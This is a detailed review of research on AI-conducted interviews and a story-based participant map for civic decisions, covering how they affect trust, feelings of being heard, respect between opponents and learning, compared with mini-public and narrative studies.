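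In a Dutch experiment described in the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, 796 people watched a cartoon about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their town. In the cartoon, the mayor and councillors either made the decision alone or followed a forum of 40 residents chosen by lot. The forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for getting the preferred outcome. In another experiment, about whether to spend money on police or on social workers in schools, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.24, compared with 0.04 for getting the preferred outcome.

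The two teams disagree less than it seems. Nine of the 12 experiments reuse data that Esaiasson's team collected, but Werner and Marien looked at whether people found the process fair, while Esaiasson's team looked at whether they would accept the decision. Participation can make the process seem much fairer to people while making them only slightly more willing to accept the decision. Werner and Marien's comparison is more useful to a city choosing a procedure, but the Swedish acceptance results are a better test of the claim that people will accept decisions they opposed.

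The MIT comparison falls short of Werner and Marien's standard in one respect. A city council normally debates in public, records who voted for what and has to answer reporters' questions. Participants without the map got less than that, and some said they would expect public counts and identifiable officials in a municipal election. Some of the map's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a group that was worse off than ordinary voters.

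*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an experiment that resembles the MIT one in that every participant lost, but it used a more realistic comparison. Researchers asked 1,309 Irish adults about a basic income of €200 a week, then described to each a decision that went against their preference. Either parliament or a referendum made the decision, and in two thirds of the cases a mini-public had first made a recommendation. All participants read that the media had widely debated the proposal. Involving a mini-public raised perceived fairness by 0.27 standard deviations and acceptance by 0.14. A referendum raised them by 0.57 and 0.45.

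Once again, fairness rose more than acceptance. The map's effects of 0.71 on trust and 0.34 on adherence are hard to compare with the smaller effects of the Irish mini-public, because participants compared the mini-public with a familiar parliamentary process and the map with a nearly blank page. The Irish gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. If the same holds for AI platforms, they may help most with the citizens governments find hardest to convince.

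The Irish experiment also tested what happens when parliament or voters overrule a mini-public, a situation the MIT designers ruled out. When the final decision followed the mini-public's recommendation, acceptance rose by 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the recommendation was overruled, the gain was 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In that case, the mini-public had agreed with the participants, but the decision still went against them. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites another study in which ignoring a mini-public's advice made a decision seem less legitimate than not consulting one.

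The researchers selected the crowd on the MIT map so that it always leaned the same way as the result. A city that used the platform for advice could not guarantee that match. If residents saw a map full of neighbours who supported a wage increase and then watched the council reject it, they would have new evidence that the council had ignored them. Judging by the Irish results, the gain in legitimacy could disappear.

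### Real losers

Fewer studies cover people who lose real votes after hearing the other side. In *Determinants of Citizens' Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions*, a review that draws on more than 20,000 articles, Remcho observes that scholars have mostly studied whether losers accept election results and know far less about whether they accept policy decisions.

In June 2023, 100 residents of Longueuil, a Montreal suburb of about 250,000 people, spent a weekend discussing changes to local elections, such as internet voting and compulsory voting. They heard experts, talked in small groups and voted by secret ballot on four proposals. Blais, Daoust and colleagues studied these residents in *Losers’ consent in a deliberative assembly*. According to the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*, participants were very satisfied with the process whichever way they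 had voted.

These residents had actually lost a vote, and they had talked with the people who outvoted them. But the assembly was only advisory, and its members were more interested in politics than most people. Few residents are likely to feel as strongly about the date of a local election as about immigration or their wages. There was also no comparison group that voted without deliberating, so the residents might have been satisfied even if they hadn't deliberated.

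Much simpler measures may also help. *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, another appendix from the Norwegian research, reports that losing lowered perceived fairness by 0.93 points from an average of 4.79. A general message encouraging people to accept defeat gracefully raised it by about the same amount among those who lost. The research again measured perceived fairness, not compliance. But a platform that needs 45-minute interviews, voice recordings and a map ought to do better than a short message, and nobody has yet compared the two.

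## What does being interviewed by an AI add?

In the MIT experiment, people who took the AI interview felt much more heard than people who just voted, and thought they had learned more about the issues. But they trusted the decisions only slightly more and were hardly more willing to go along with them. The map also seems to have helped interviewees less than everyone else, which would be a drawback for a city that hopes to interview its residents and then show them the results.

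### What the interview changed

In the equation above, β₁ is the effect of the interview on people who did not see the map. Fulay and colleagues estimate it at 0.51 standard deviations for feeling heard (90% interval 0.25 to 0.76) and 0.47 for learning about the topics (0.16 to 0.78). The estimates for trust (0.19), willingness to adhere (0.11) and respect for other participants (0.02) are small enough that they could be due to chance.

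The 0.51 is an average over three questions that don't measure the same thing well (their reliability is 0.55), and most of the effect comes from one of them. Agreement with "I felt heard during this process" rose by 1.99 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement that "my input was valuable" rose by 0.63 points, which is not significant after adjustment. Answers to the third question, which asked whether the proposals failed to reflect participants' opinions and experiences, didn't change. Fulay and colleagues suspect that they worded it badly. So the interview made people feel much more heard, but there is much less evidence that it made them think their contribution counted.

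Interviewees without the map agreed more strongly, by 1.13 points, that they felt better informed about why people disagree over the minimum wage. This is strange, because the interviewer told them nothing about the other participants. Fulay and colleagues suggest that reflecting on one's own beliefs can feel like learning. That is plausible, since someone who has to list her concerns about a $30 wage may work out an opponent's reasons herself. But people may also just assume they learned something after spending 45 minutes on a subject.

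### The map did less for people who had been interviewed

The map's effect on trust was 0.71 standard deviations without an interview but only 0.18 with one, a reduction of 0.53. Its effect was also smaller with an interview for topic learning (0.72 instead of 0.93, a reduction of 0.21) and for feeling connected to other participants (0.50 instead of 0.82, a reduction of 0.32).

Adding up the coefficients shows where each group ended up, compared with people who had neither the interview nor the map:

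| Outcome (standard deviations) | Interview only | Map only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Trust | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Willingness to adhere | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Topic learning | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Connection | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

On everything except feeling heard, the people who had only the map came out highest.

The true values could be quite different from these estimates. The 90% interval for the 0.53 reduction in trust runs from 0.11 to 0.95. The four groups are of similar size, so the map's effect on interviewees is probably about as uncertain as its effect on the others, roughly 0.3 either way. For interviewees' trust, that range runs from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 0.5. Four of the 18 outcomes had an interaction with a p-value below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about two. The interaction estimates are fairly consistent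 in direction, with 14 of the 18 negative, but many of the outcomes measure overlapping things.

If the estimates are roughly right, their importance depends on how many people a platform interviews. If a city of 100,000 voters interviewed 500 residents and showed everyone the map, almost all voters would resemble the map-only group, and the larger effects would apply to them. But much of the appeal of AI interviews is that they are cheap enough to use with everybody, and in that case the smaller effects would apply to nearly the whole electorate.

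### Disappointment, a ceiling or different people?

Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and reacted worse when it went against them. If that were the whole explanation, the interview should also have lowered trust among people who saw only the result, since they lost the same three votes, but their trust was slightly higher. Disappointment could still explain the pattern if seeing the map triggered it. For example, someone who has talked about her rent for 45 minutes may mind losing more once she sees that most of the crowd leans the other way and that her story is one of dozens.

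Another possible explanation is a ceiling effect, in which interviewees may already have gained most of what the process could give them. This might apply to topic learning, where the interview had an effect of its own, but it doesn't fit the trust results, where the interview had added little. A ceiling should also leave people who had both the interview and the map at least as high as people who had only the map, but they scored lower.

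Only interviewees could also see their own avatar on the map, with a predicted level of support. About 18% of the predictions were wrong, so if the errors were independent, nearly half of the interviewees would have seen at least one mistake about themselves across the three proposals. Seeing such a mistake gives an interviewee good reason to doubt what the map shows about others. The researchers could use their existing data to test for this doubt by comparing interviewees whose predictions were right with those whose predictions were wrong.

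The difference may also have had nothing to do with the interview. Fulay and colleagues call the study a randomised controlled trial with four conditions, but participants do not seem to have been randomly assigned to the interview, since those without one were new recruits. Both groups passed the same filters, but people who sign up to discuss their lives for 45 minutes may still differ from those who answer an advertisement to vote on proposals, for example in how talkative they are or how seriously they take a study. The analysis doesn't control for either.

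This affects some results more than others. If people within each group were randomly assigned to see the map, 0.71 and 0.18 are both fair estimates of the map's effect, and only the reason for the gap between them is in doubt. The two-point rise in feeling heard is probably also real, because it's very large and the interview is an obvious cause. The interview's effect on learning is less certain. A better design would recruit everyone for an interview, then randomly assign half to have it before the vote and half afterwards.

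### How much people tell an AI

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned AI interviews in a survey of 2,243 Americans about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. Some people got only multiple-choice questions. Others also had to answer "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", and others chatted in writing with an AI that was supposed to ask at most three follow-up questions. Answers to the AI were more than twice as long as answers to the fixed question, with 70 more words per person on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. People interviewed by the AI also gave 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. One author works for CloudResearch, which makes the chatbot, but the team registered its research questions in advance.

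A fixed question is an easy comparison, though. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with two trained but non-expert human interviewers in text chats with 41 university students about asking for help with their studies. The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to write a question and the humans took 39. It asked 31 questions on average, compared with the humans' 14. Individual answers to the AI were shorter (112 characters against 150) and slightly less specific (3.6 against 3.8 on a five-point scale), but both differences could be due to chance. With so few students, the humans' true advantage in specificity could also be as large as 0.7 points. The AI was a small model running on the researchers' own equipment, so a city could conduct text interviews without sending residents' answers to an outside company.

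The participant map depends on stories, and getting more text from people doesn't necessarily produce more of them. Guven and colleagues report that both kinds of interviewer had trouble getting developed accounts of experience. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview Germans about migration and classified what 571 of them said. About half of their arguments were claims and judgements, and only about a tenth were anecdotes. The MIT script asks directly for personal experiences, which probably helps, but many interviewees still had no story that scored high enough for the system to feature it.

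Interviewees don't always notice the benefit of follow-up questions. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), only 13 of 66 respondents said the follow-ups helped them give more detailed answers, while 19 found the questions too generic.

There is little evidence on whether people are more candid with an AI. Some MIT participants found it easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. Another avoided sensitive subjects because of worries about anonymity, which was sensible given that strangers would hear the recordings. In the student interviews, five of the 20 people who talked to the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 who talked to a human did. People may feel less obliged to answer a machine, which could make the answers they do give more honest. But the skipping could also mean that they took the interview less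 seriously or were tired of so many questions.

### Satisfaction and drop-out

People generally don't mind AI interviews. In the Ohio State experiment, those who chatted with the AI took up to twice as long for the same $3, and their satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale. Of their comments about the AI, 470 were positive and 126 were critical. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) also found that a chatbot got more detailed answers in an experiment with 1,800 people, though it made the respondents' experience slightly worse.

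The German results are more of a warning for the MIT design. People who finished the AI interview rated it at least as highly as an ordinary survey on most questions, yet many said they would prefer the survey next time. Those ratings also leave out everyone who gave up. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to voice, text or a choice between the two, but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because they couldn't match the interviews to the survey answers. Many of the other missing participants had dropped out, mostly from the group that had to use voice. Those given a choice overwhelmingly chose text.

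By contrast, only 10 of the 2,253 people who began the Ohio State survey didn't finish it, and all 10 left before the AI interview. That interview was short and written, while the MIT interview was long and had to be spoken because the map plays people's voices. A city could offer a written version to residents who don't want to talk, but their stories would lack the voices that many MIT participants valued.

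Newer models aren't always better interviewers either. When Wuttke and colleagues gave the newly released GPT-5 the instructions they had written for GPT-4o, the interviews lost focus and became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o.

### Does explaining a view change it?

An AI interview before a vote could affect how people vote. Austin and colleagues tested this by asking some people for their position after the interview instead of before it. Support for letting undocumented immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale when the interview came first. They found no such effect for tariffs. The AI rarely argued with people, so biased questioning probably doesn't explain the shift. The team can't say why it happened on only one issue.

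They also asked people for their position before the interview and again at the end of the survey. The share of interviewed people who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher than in the multiple-choice group on immigration, and 8 points higher on tariffs. On average, the changes made positions slightly more extreme, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. The larger figure is equivalent to about six people in every hundred moving one step away from the middle while everyone else stayed put. The fixed "why" question had a similar but less certain effect (0.057 and 0.024), so the shift may come from giving reasons rather than from the AI in particular.

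The MIT interview had almost no measurable effect on people's policy positions (−0.04 standard deviations). Interviewees' reported beliefs about using race and gender in hiring were 0.63 points stronger, but this was the only clear result among nine questions about certainty.

An AI that argues back has a different effect from one that only listens. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side against an AI softened their position and thought better of their opponents, though their views on three other issues did not change. The MIT interviewer pushed back a little when it asked about the drawbacks of a $30 minimum wage. Designers who want interviews to make people more open to opposing views could add more such questions, but the interviewer would then influence the opinions it is supposed to record.

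### Heard by whom?

One participant who was interviewed but didn't have the map said, "I did feel heard... I really did". Others who had both the interview and the map were less sure they had been heard, because they couldn't tell whether any other participant had opened their profile. One wanted a guarantee that every profile would reach a minimum number of voters.

They were right to wonder, because someone whom the system never featured could expect about one listener per proposal. This estimate assumes that each of the 86 map users opened about four profiles per proposal, three of them featured, which leaves about 86 openings to share among some 90 interviewees. On domestic hiring, only 19 people qualified to be featured, so about 70 others spoke for 45 minutes and reached almost nobody on that subject.

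The survey answers show the same split between being listened to and being heard. Among people who saw the map, interviewees agreed 2.13 points more strongly than non-interviewees that they "felt heard" (1.99 plus 0.14), but 0.50 points less strongly that their input was valuable (0.63 minus 1.13). The second figure is imprecise, but it fits the doubts people expressed afterwards.

The experiment also bears on Lind and Tyler's idea that a hearing helps people who lose by giving them standing in the group. The AI interview made people feel heard but barely changed their trust in the decision or their willingness to accept it. Perhaps an AI can't give people that standing because it isn't a member of the group and has no authority in it. Or perhaps feeling heard matters less for acceptance than the theory suggests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no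 human interviewers.

Job interviews offer a partial comparison. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) summarises a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI or a choice of the two. Applicants rated the AI and human interviews similarly. Those who spoke to the AI reported half as much gender discrimination, according to Brian Jabarian, one of the researchers, quoted by the University of Chicago's Booth business school. But human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, so these applicants were also speaking to someone with power over the result.

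The MIT participants had no such listener. Fulay and colleagues consider showing people how often others have viewed their profile, but they worry that this would reward extreme or theatrical stories, as social media does. A city could avoid that problem by having a council member listen to a random selection of interviews and reply to them publicly.

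## Does hearing others' experiences build respect between people who disagree?

In the MIT experiment, people who explored the map respected the other participants more, saw them as more rational and felt more connected to them than people who saw only the result. But they were no more interested in talking to the other participants. In other experiments, personal stories also increased respect more than they increased willingness to talk.

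### More respect, but no more interest in talking

Fulay and colleagues estimate these effects of the map on people who had not taken the AI interview:

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling connected to others | 0.82 | 0.48 to 1.16 |
| Respect | 0.58 | 0.34 to 0.83 |
| Seeing others as rational | 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.70 |
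| Common ground | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| Curiosity about others | −0.10 | −0.46 to 0.27 |
| Willingness to interact | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.20 |

The results for connection, respect and rationality would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the 18 outcomes tested, but those for perspective-taking and common ground would not. The common ground estimate is probably too low, however, because the average seems to include an attention check ("I am reading all of the questions in this survey carefully") that the map could hardly affect. Without it, the effect would be about 0.5.

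Most of these questions asked about "the other participants", who included people on the same side. Each map user heard one person from each third of the support scale, so some of the extra respect may have been for people they agreed with. On a seven-point scale, agreement with a statement about respecting the people behind the proposals rose by 1.00 point, while agreement with one about respecting people who supported a decision the participant disagreed with rose by 0.67 points. Chance could explain the difference, but the second statement is the better measure of respect between people who disagree.

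The map raised respect less among people who had taken the AI interview (only 0.23 standard deviations), but it improved their view of others' rationality almost as much as it did for everyone else (0.51).

The team measured curiosity and willingness to interact with one question each, so these results are less reliable than the others. Still, the interval for willingness ends at 0.20, so a large increase is unlikely. The team also found no effect (−0.02 points) on a more general statement about being willing to interact with someone who disagrees on political issues.

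In the follow-up interviews, some participants explained why they would keep their distance. One, who had heard the recordings, said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story", because there had been no two-way exchange. Another worried that a conversation with someone so opposed to them wouldn't end well "for either of us". The map can make a disagreement easier to understand while also showing people how deep it is.

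Curiosity may also have stayed the same because the map had already satisfied it. In the survey, people said whether they wanted to learn *more* about the others, and map users had just spent several minutes learning about them. People without the map had learned nothing about the other voters, and one asked for "even a brief session" with them. The number of people who used the map's button to request a conversation would be better evidence than either survey question.

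### Why an experience might earn more respect than a fact

The MIT map's focus on personal stories draws on research by Kubin and colleagues, who ran 15 studies. Emily Kubin also co-wrote the MIT paper, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

When people judged particular opponents, they respected those who relied on personal experience more than those who relied on facts. In one experiment, 1,565 people read about an opponent on gun policy who relied either on a real statistic or on a real experience that another participant had described. Respect averaged 4.71 out of 7 for opponents with an experience and 4.28 for those with a statistic. Most people expect facts to earn more respect. When researchers asked 251 people what would make them respect someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue, 56% mentioned facts and statistics and 21% mentioned personal experience.

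The proposed explanation is that personal experiences are harder to dispute than statistics. Suppose a gun owner tells a supporter of gun control that murder rates were higher under the assault weapons ban. The listener can question the source or cite another number. If the gun owner instead says that he once used his gun to protect his family from an intruder, the listener has no such reply, and he can see how the event led to the opinion. The listener may still want stricter laws, but he no longer sees the gun owner as irrational and so respects him more.

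To test this, the researchers had 508 people read about someone who agreed or disagreed with them on a moral issue, such as guns, or an ordinary one, such as blenders. That person gave either a fact or an experience to support their view. People had the most doubts when an opponent used facts on a moral issue. In the other situations, they respected someone who gave facts as much as someone who gave an experience. So personal stories may help in a dispute about immigration or race but add little to one about bus timetables.

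The evidence that hearing experiences increases respect is stronger than the evidence for how it does so. The researchers randomly assigned the fact or the experience, but they measured doubt and perceived rationality without randomly assigning them. People who already respected the opponent for some other reason may have doubted him less as a result.

An experience can also be hard to dispute without being good evidence. In another study, 1,412 people judged opponents who disagreed with them about immigration policy. They rated an ordinary person's experience as truer (4.77 out of 7) than the findings of a scientist who had researched the subject (4.47) or facts cited by an ordinary person (3.75). Ruth's opponents would probably also find her account of closing her laundry on Saturdays truer than research or cited facts, although one laundry is weak evidence of how a $30 minimum wage affects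 employment.

This gives an advantage to people with a story to tell. Someone who opposes the increase because of research on employment would get a low score for experience, and the MIT software would probably not feature them. If the best case for one side is statistical, listeners may hear a weaker version of it.

### Would any reason have done?

As with trust, the increase in respect could have come from the stories or from getting any explanation at all.

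Kubin and colleagues had 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them about gun policy and who gave an experience, facts or no reason for her view. Respect for her averaged 5.40 when she gave an experience, 5.05 when she gave facts and 4.70 when she gave no reason. The gap between an experience and no reason is about 0.56 standard deviations, nearly the same as the MIT map's effect on respect. Half of that gap came from giving any reason, since facts alone raised respect by 0.35 points.

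If the map worked similarly, a written list of arguments could have produced about half of the map's effect on respect. The match between the two figures may be a coincidence, because the MIT participants heard several real people talk about three subjects, while the other participants read a short description of one person. Still, a written list might help a city that can't afford interviews.

### Does the finding hold up elsewhere?

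Most of the experiments used short written descriptions, but a few came closer to real arguments. In one, members of the research team posed as passers-by and talked about guns with 153 people in two North Carolina cities, always taking the opposite side. Coders who didn't know the purpose of each conversation judged that people treated an opponent who drew on personal experiences as more rational, respected them more and were more willing to engage with them. In another, 425 people read *New York Times* opinion articles they disagreed with. Respect for the author averaged 5.43 when the article relied on experience and 4.61 when it relied on facts. The study used only four articles, so other differences between them could also have affected the ratings.

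The results were weaker on television. In 137 interviews of conservatives by CNN hosts or liberals by Fox News hosts, hosts treated guests as somewhat more rational when the guests talked more about experience than facts (a correlation of 0.20), but the overall association with respect was not significant. Hosts have an audience and a reputation to protect, so they may be less free to show respect for an opponent.

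Kubin and colleagues combined their experiments and estimated that experiences raised respect by 0.58 points more than facts did, and willingness to interact by 0.22 points more. They also report much larger standardised effects, of 1.86 and 1.07 respectively. These are difficult to believe, because no experiment whose averages the article gives has an effect on respect anywhere near 1.86.

The smaller gain in willingness to interact, 0.22 points, is consistent with the MIT results, where the interval for that question runs from −0.68 to 0.28 points. The MIT experiment was too small to detect an increase of that size. The stories may make people slightly more willing to interact, but the effect is probably too small to notice in a city.

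A separate team reached similar conclusions about trust in *Personal Narratives Build Trust Across Ideological Divides* (Hagmann, Minson and Tinsley, 2021), which reports five preregistered experiments (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data). People found those who supported their opinions with personal experiences more trustworthy than those who used data or stories about someone else. Trust was higher when the story revealed a hardship, apparently because the speaker seemed vulnerable. Kubin and her co-authors found the same pattern for respect. Respect ratings were 5.34 for an opponent who had used a gun against an intruder, 4.55 for one who had taken a firearm safety course, and 3.95 for one who cited facts.

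The finding holds only partly in Germany. In follow-up research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the benefit there was mainly among more polarised people, who disliked their opponents more to begin with. Countries with less hostile politics may therefore gain less from a platform built on personal stories.

The short biographies on the map may help too. In an experiment described by LSE (2023), some Americans read biographical details about US senators. Without the details, supporters of a senator's party and supporters of the other party rated the senator 54 points apart. With them, both groups gave warmer ratings, especially opponents, so the gap narrowed. Those readers already had strong party feelings about these famous politicians, so biographies of strangers on a map may have less bias to reduce.

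### The same school dispute told in four ways

The MIT map combines stories with voices, biographies and a picture of the crowd. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, studied story content on its own. They worked with StoryBuilder, a system that writes composite stories from residents' comments. A school district was using it while redrawing its attendance boundaries.

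For the preregistered experiment, they recruited parents of American public school students from outside the district and analysed the answers of 198. Each parent read four stories about changing school boundaries to increase diversity, two in favour and two against. The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four versions:

- experience-heavy stories, which concentrated on events
- opinion-heavy stories, which concentrated on judgements
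- mixed stories
- raw excerpts from residents' comments, with minimal editing

Experience-heavy stories averaged higher than opinion-heavy ones for both respect (3.72 versus 3.29 out of 5) and trust (3.64 versus 3.26). Mixed stories averaged 3.77 for respect and had no clear advantage in trust. The type of story explained about 7% of the variation in respect and 5% in trust, so most of the differences between parents had other causes.

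The comparison with raw excerpts is less certain. In the main analysis, the only clear differences were between types of AI-written story. In a second analysis, run to check the first, experience-heavy stories scored 0.32 points higher than raw excerpts for respect and 0.35 higher for trust, and mixed stories scored 0.34 higher for respect. These figures imply that raw excerpts scored about 3.4 for respect, slightly more than opinion-heavy stories. Rewriting comments as stories therefore seems to help only if the stories keep the events described in the comments.

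Better editing may explain part of the advantage that the AI's version of residents' experiences had over their own words in earning respect. The raw excerpts were written text, while the AI had turned its material into short, coherent stories. The MIT system tries to get some of the same benefit by choosing the best passages from an interview and playing them unchanged. Parents also gave their ratings before learning whether an AI had written what they read, and some of them reacted badly when they found out.

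Overney and colleagues describe the results as respect and trust across differences, but they averaged each parent's ratings of all four stories. About half of those stories probably supported the parent's own side, whatever their view on school diversity. The experiment shows that people value an account more when it describes events, but it gives less direct evidence about how they treat people they disagree with. Separating the ratings of stories that parents agreed and disagreed with would show this without any new data.

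The stories didn't change what parents thought about diversity in schools. Before and after reading, parents rated how it would affect education quality and their own child's opportunities, sense of belonging and safety. The average change did not differ significantly between the four groups. The stories also didn't affect whether parents thought more about their own family or about the whole district. Parents who gave higher ratings for respect were hardly more likely to change their position, so respect doesn't seem to be a step towards persuasion here.

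As in the MIT experiment, sharing experiences did not increase curiosity. Parents were no more eager to speak with people who told experience-heavy stories than with people who gave opinions.

### What a voice adds

Several MIT participants thought the recordings had made the difference. One said that hearing people's voices and seeing their backgrounds "made them seem like actual real people behind opinions". Another said the audio made other people's emotions easier to understand.

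Experiments by Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley, reported by PsyPost, suggest that people dehumanise opponents less when they hear them speak. In the first, 322 people watched, heard or read someone's opinion about war, abortion or music. They tended to judge speakers they disagreed with as less capable of thought and feeling, but did so less when they heard the speaker than when they read a transcript of the same words. The second experiment, with 575 people, used supporters of candidates in the 2016 US presidential election and added statements the speakers had written themselves. People again dehumanised opponents less when they could hear them.

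Bevis and colleagues point out that speech could help in two ways. A voice carries tone and hesitation, which may show that the speaker is thinking. People also choose different words when they talk than when they write, and those words may be less likely to annoy an opponent. The first dehumanisation experiment compared recordings with transcripts, which contain the same words without the voice, so its result suggests that the voice itself matters. A written version of the MIT map would probably lose part of the effect, even if it quoted every interview exactly.

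Software can reduce the privacy risk of real recordings by disguising a voice while keeping its expression. Kang, Hughes and Roy (2024), in *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue*, compared two methods on stories from recorded community conversations. Voice conversion makes the speaker sound like a different person but keeps the original rhythm and emphasis. Text-to-speech replaces the recording with a synthetic voice reading the words. Among 1,500 listeners, converted voices came across almost like real ones. The team also asked 21 participants in such conversations to judge disguised versions of their own stories, and concluded that conversion was especially suitable. A city could therefore offer voice conversion to residents who have something to lose by speaking, such as an employee describing discrimination at work.

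The MIT data are weak evidence of how much listening is needed. Map users who listened to more audio felt 0.28 standard deviations more connected to others (90% interval 0.04 to 0.52). But people probably listen longer to speakers they like, so the connection may have come first. An experiment that gave half the users recordings and the other half transcripts would avoid this problem.

### "Sob stories"

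Some MIT participants were unimpressed by the stories. One, who had been interviewed and had seen the map, thought isolated "sob stories" couldn't justify a policy affecting everyone, and wanted people to answer the arguments against their position. Another gave little weight to people who supported a higher minimum wage because it would raise their own pay, but took a nurse's account of staff shortages seriously because it described a problem beyond her own life. A third suggested asking interviewees what sources they had used to form their views.

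These participants' distinction was reasonable, because a listener can respect Ruth and believe her account of her Saturdays but still think her experience is a poor guide to national policy. Hagmann and colleagues found that people made a similar distinction when choosing whom to work with. For tasks that required trust, people preferred someone who had written a personal story, while for tasks that required cognitive ability they preferred someone who had written an argument based on data, and choosing a minimum wage requires both trust and cognitive ability.

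The design of the map may have made this complaint more common, because the software tends to select events over statements beginning with "I think". In conversation, people often use those words to explain what an experience means for a policy. If Ruth described her closed Saturdays and then said, "I think small towns need a lower minimum than big cities", the software would probably keep the event and drop the argument.

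Listeners should respect her almost as much if her argument is put back. In the school experiment, stories that mixed events with opinions earned as much respect as stories that were mostly events. Hagmann and colleagues found that adding data to a personal story did not reduce trust. Kubin and colleagues suggest, speculatively, starting a conversation with experiences and bringing in facts once it turns to policy details. The map could similarly play the story first, then the speaker's main reason in the same voice.

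### Could the stories make things worse?

In 2018, Christopher Bail and co-authors found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. Both the MIT and StoryBuilder teams cite this result as a warning. Later research suggests that brief, structured contact is safer than unmoderated exposure online. The MIT map is the safer kind, because it selects accounts of people's lives and doesn't let anyone reply with insults.

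Fulay and colleagues saw no full backfire effect, and the average results for respect and rationality clearly improved. But averages can hide a minority who react badly. If 80 of 100 people gained 1.5 points of respect and the other 20 lost one point, the average would still rise by one point, about what the MIT team found on its main question about respect. One participant who used the map thought some speakers were just projecting their "disdain for the things that they went through".

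The school project gives a better idea of how such a minority might react. Overney and colleagues interviewed 21 people from the district's community. All of them recognised something in the events of at least one story, but they reacted very differently to the conclusions. People who already had strong opinions tended to accept that the events were real but reject the reasoning. One staff member, for example, said the problems were "not going to be fixed by redrawing" the boundaries. The researchers worry that stories may sometimes help such people defend their original position. With so few interviews and no comparison group, they can't tell whether the stories hardened anyone's view or only prompted people to express it.

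### How long does the respect last?

The MIT survey came right after the vote, and parents in the school experiment answered within a 15-minute session, so neither experiment can show whether people still respected their opponents a week later, when they were back among friends who shared their views.

The best evidence of lasting effects comes from doorstep conversations. In three field experiments by Kalla and Broockman (2019), 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven US locations about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, arguments alone had no effect on voters' prejudice or support for policies that exclude immigrants. Conversations in which canvassers and voters exchanged stories without judging each other reduced such attitudes, and the effect lasted.

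The map offers only part of such a conversation, since its users hear stories but can't tell their own, though that may be enough. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, separated several ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about someone else's experience. Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* describes another large field experiment, in which a personal story shifted views on immigration for a long time. When canvassers also listened especially well, people liked the conversation more and became less defensive, but their views didn't shift any further.

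These experiments measured attitudes towards immigrants and transgender people. Respect for a political opponent may fade faster, because the next argument about the same policy can undo it. The canvassers also spoke to voters in person, while MIT participants only heard recordings. The MIT interviewees had already come back once to vote, so a short survey a month later would have been a practical way to check whether any gain in respect lasted.

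## Do participants learn from one another, and does it change their votes?

People who used the MIT map said they had learned a lot about the issues and about one another. There is much less evidence that they knew more facts or could predict other people's views. On average, their support for the three proposals hardly changed. Longer forms of deliberation, with briefing materials and discussion, have increased participants' knowledge and changed their opinions.

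"Learning" can mean several things. Suppose Daniel, who supports a $30 minimum wage, hears Ruth describe closing her laundry business on Saturdays. He may feel better informed, remember a fact a week later, get better at predicting how other shop owners would vote, or change his own vote. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Feeling informed

The map had its largest effect on learning about others. Fulay and colleagues estimated this effect at 1.42 standard deviations for people who had not taken the AI interview (90% interval 1.16 to 1.67), compared with 0.93 for learning about the topics.

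Both figures are self-reported, and the questions about others come close to asking whether participants received the treatment. One asked whether participants had "learned more about others' experiences and opinions". Map users had just spent several minutes listening to other people's experiences and opinions, while everyone else had seen only a result, so it is unsurprising that agreement rose by 2.61 points on a seven-point scale.

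Even the AI interview, in which participants heard nothing about anyone else, raised agreement with the same statement by 0.94 points, so answers to it seem to reflect more than learning.

The nine questions about topic learning have a related problem. For each proposal, participants said whether they felt more informed about it, whether they felt more informed about why people disagree over it, and whether the exercise had taught them something. Their answers were almost interchangeable (a reliability of 0.98). Real learning would probably vary more between proposals, because a participant might hear a revealing story about foreign workers and a dull one about wages. Such uniform answers suggest that participants were reporting a general feeling that the exercise was informative.

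### Predicting what other people think

Participants who understand their opponents better should be able to predict what they will say. The MIT survey measured only how confident people were that they could do this. Map users were 0.91 points more confident that they could identify the main pros and cons of a proposal. They were only 0.33 points more confident that they could predict why different people might support or oppose it, a difference that could be due to chance (90% interval −0.17 to 0.84).

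That small gain isn't necessarily a bad sign, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Someone who has heard a few stories that contradicted their expectations may also have learned that strangers are hard to predict.

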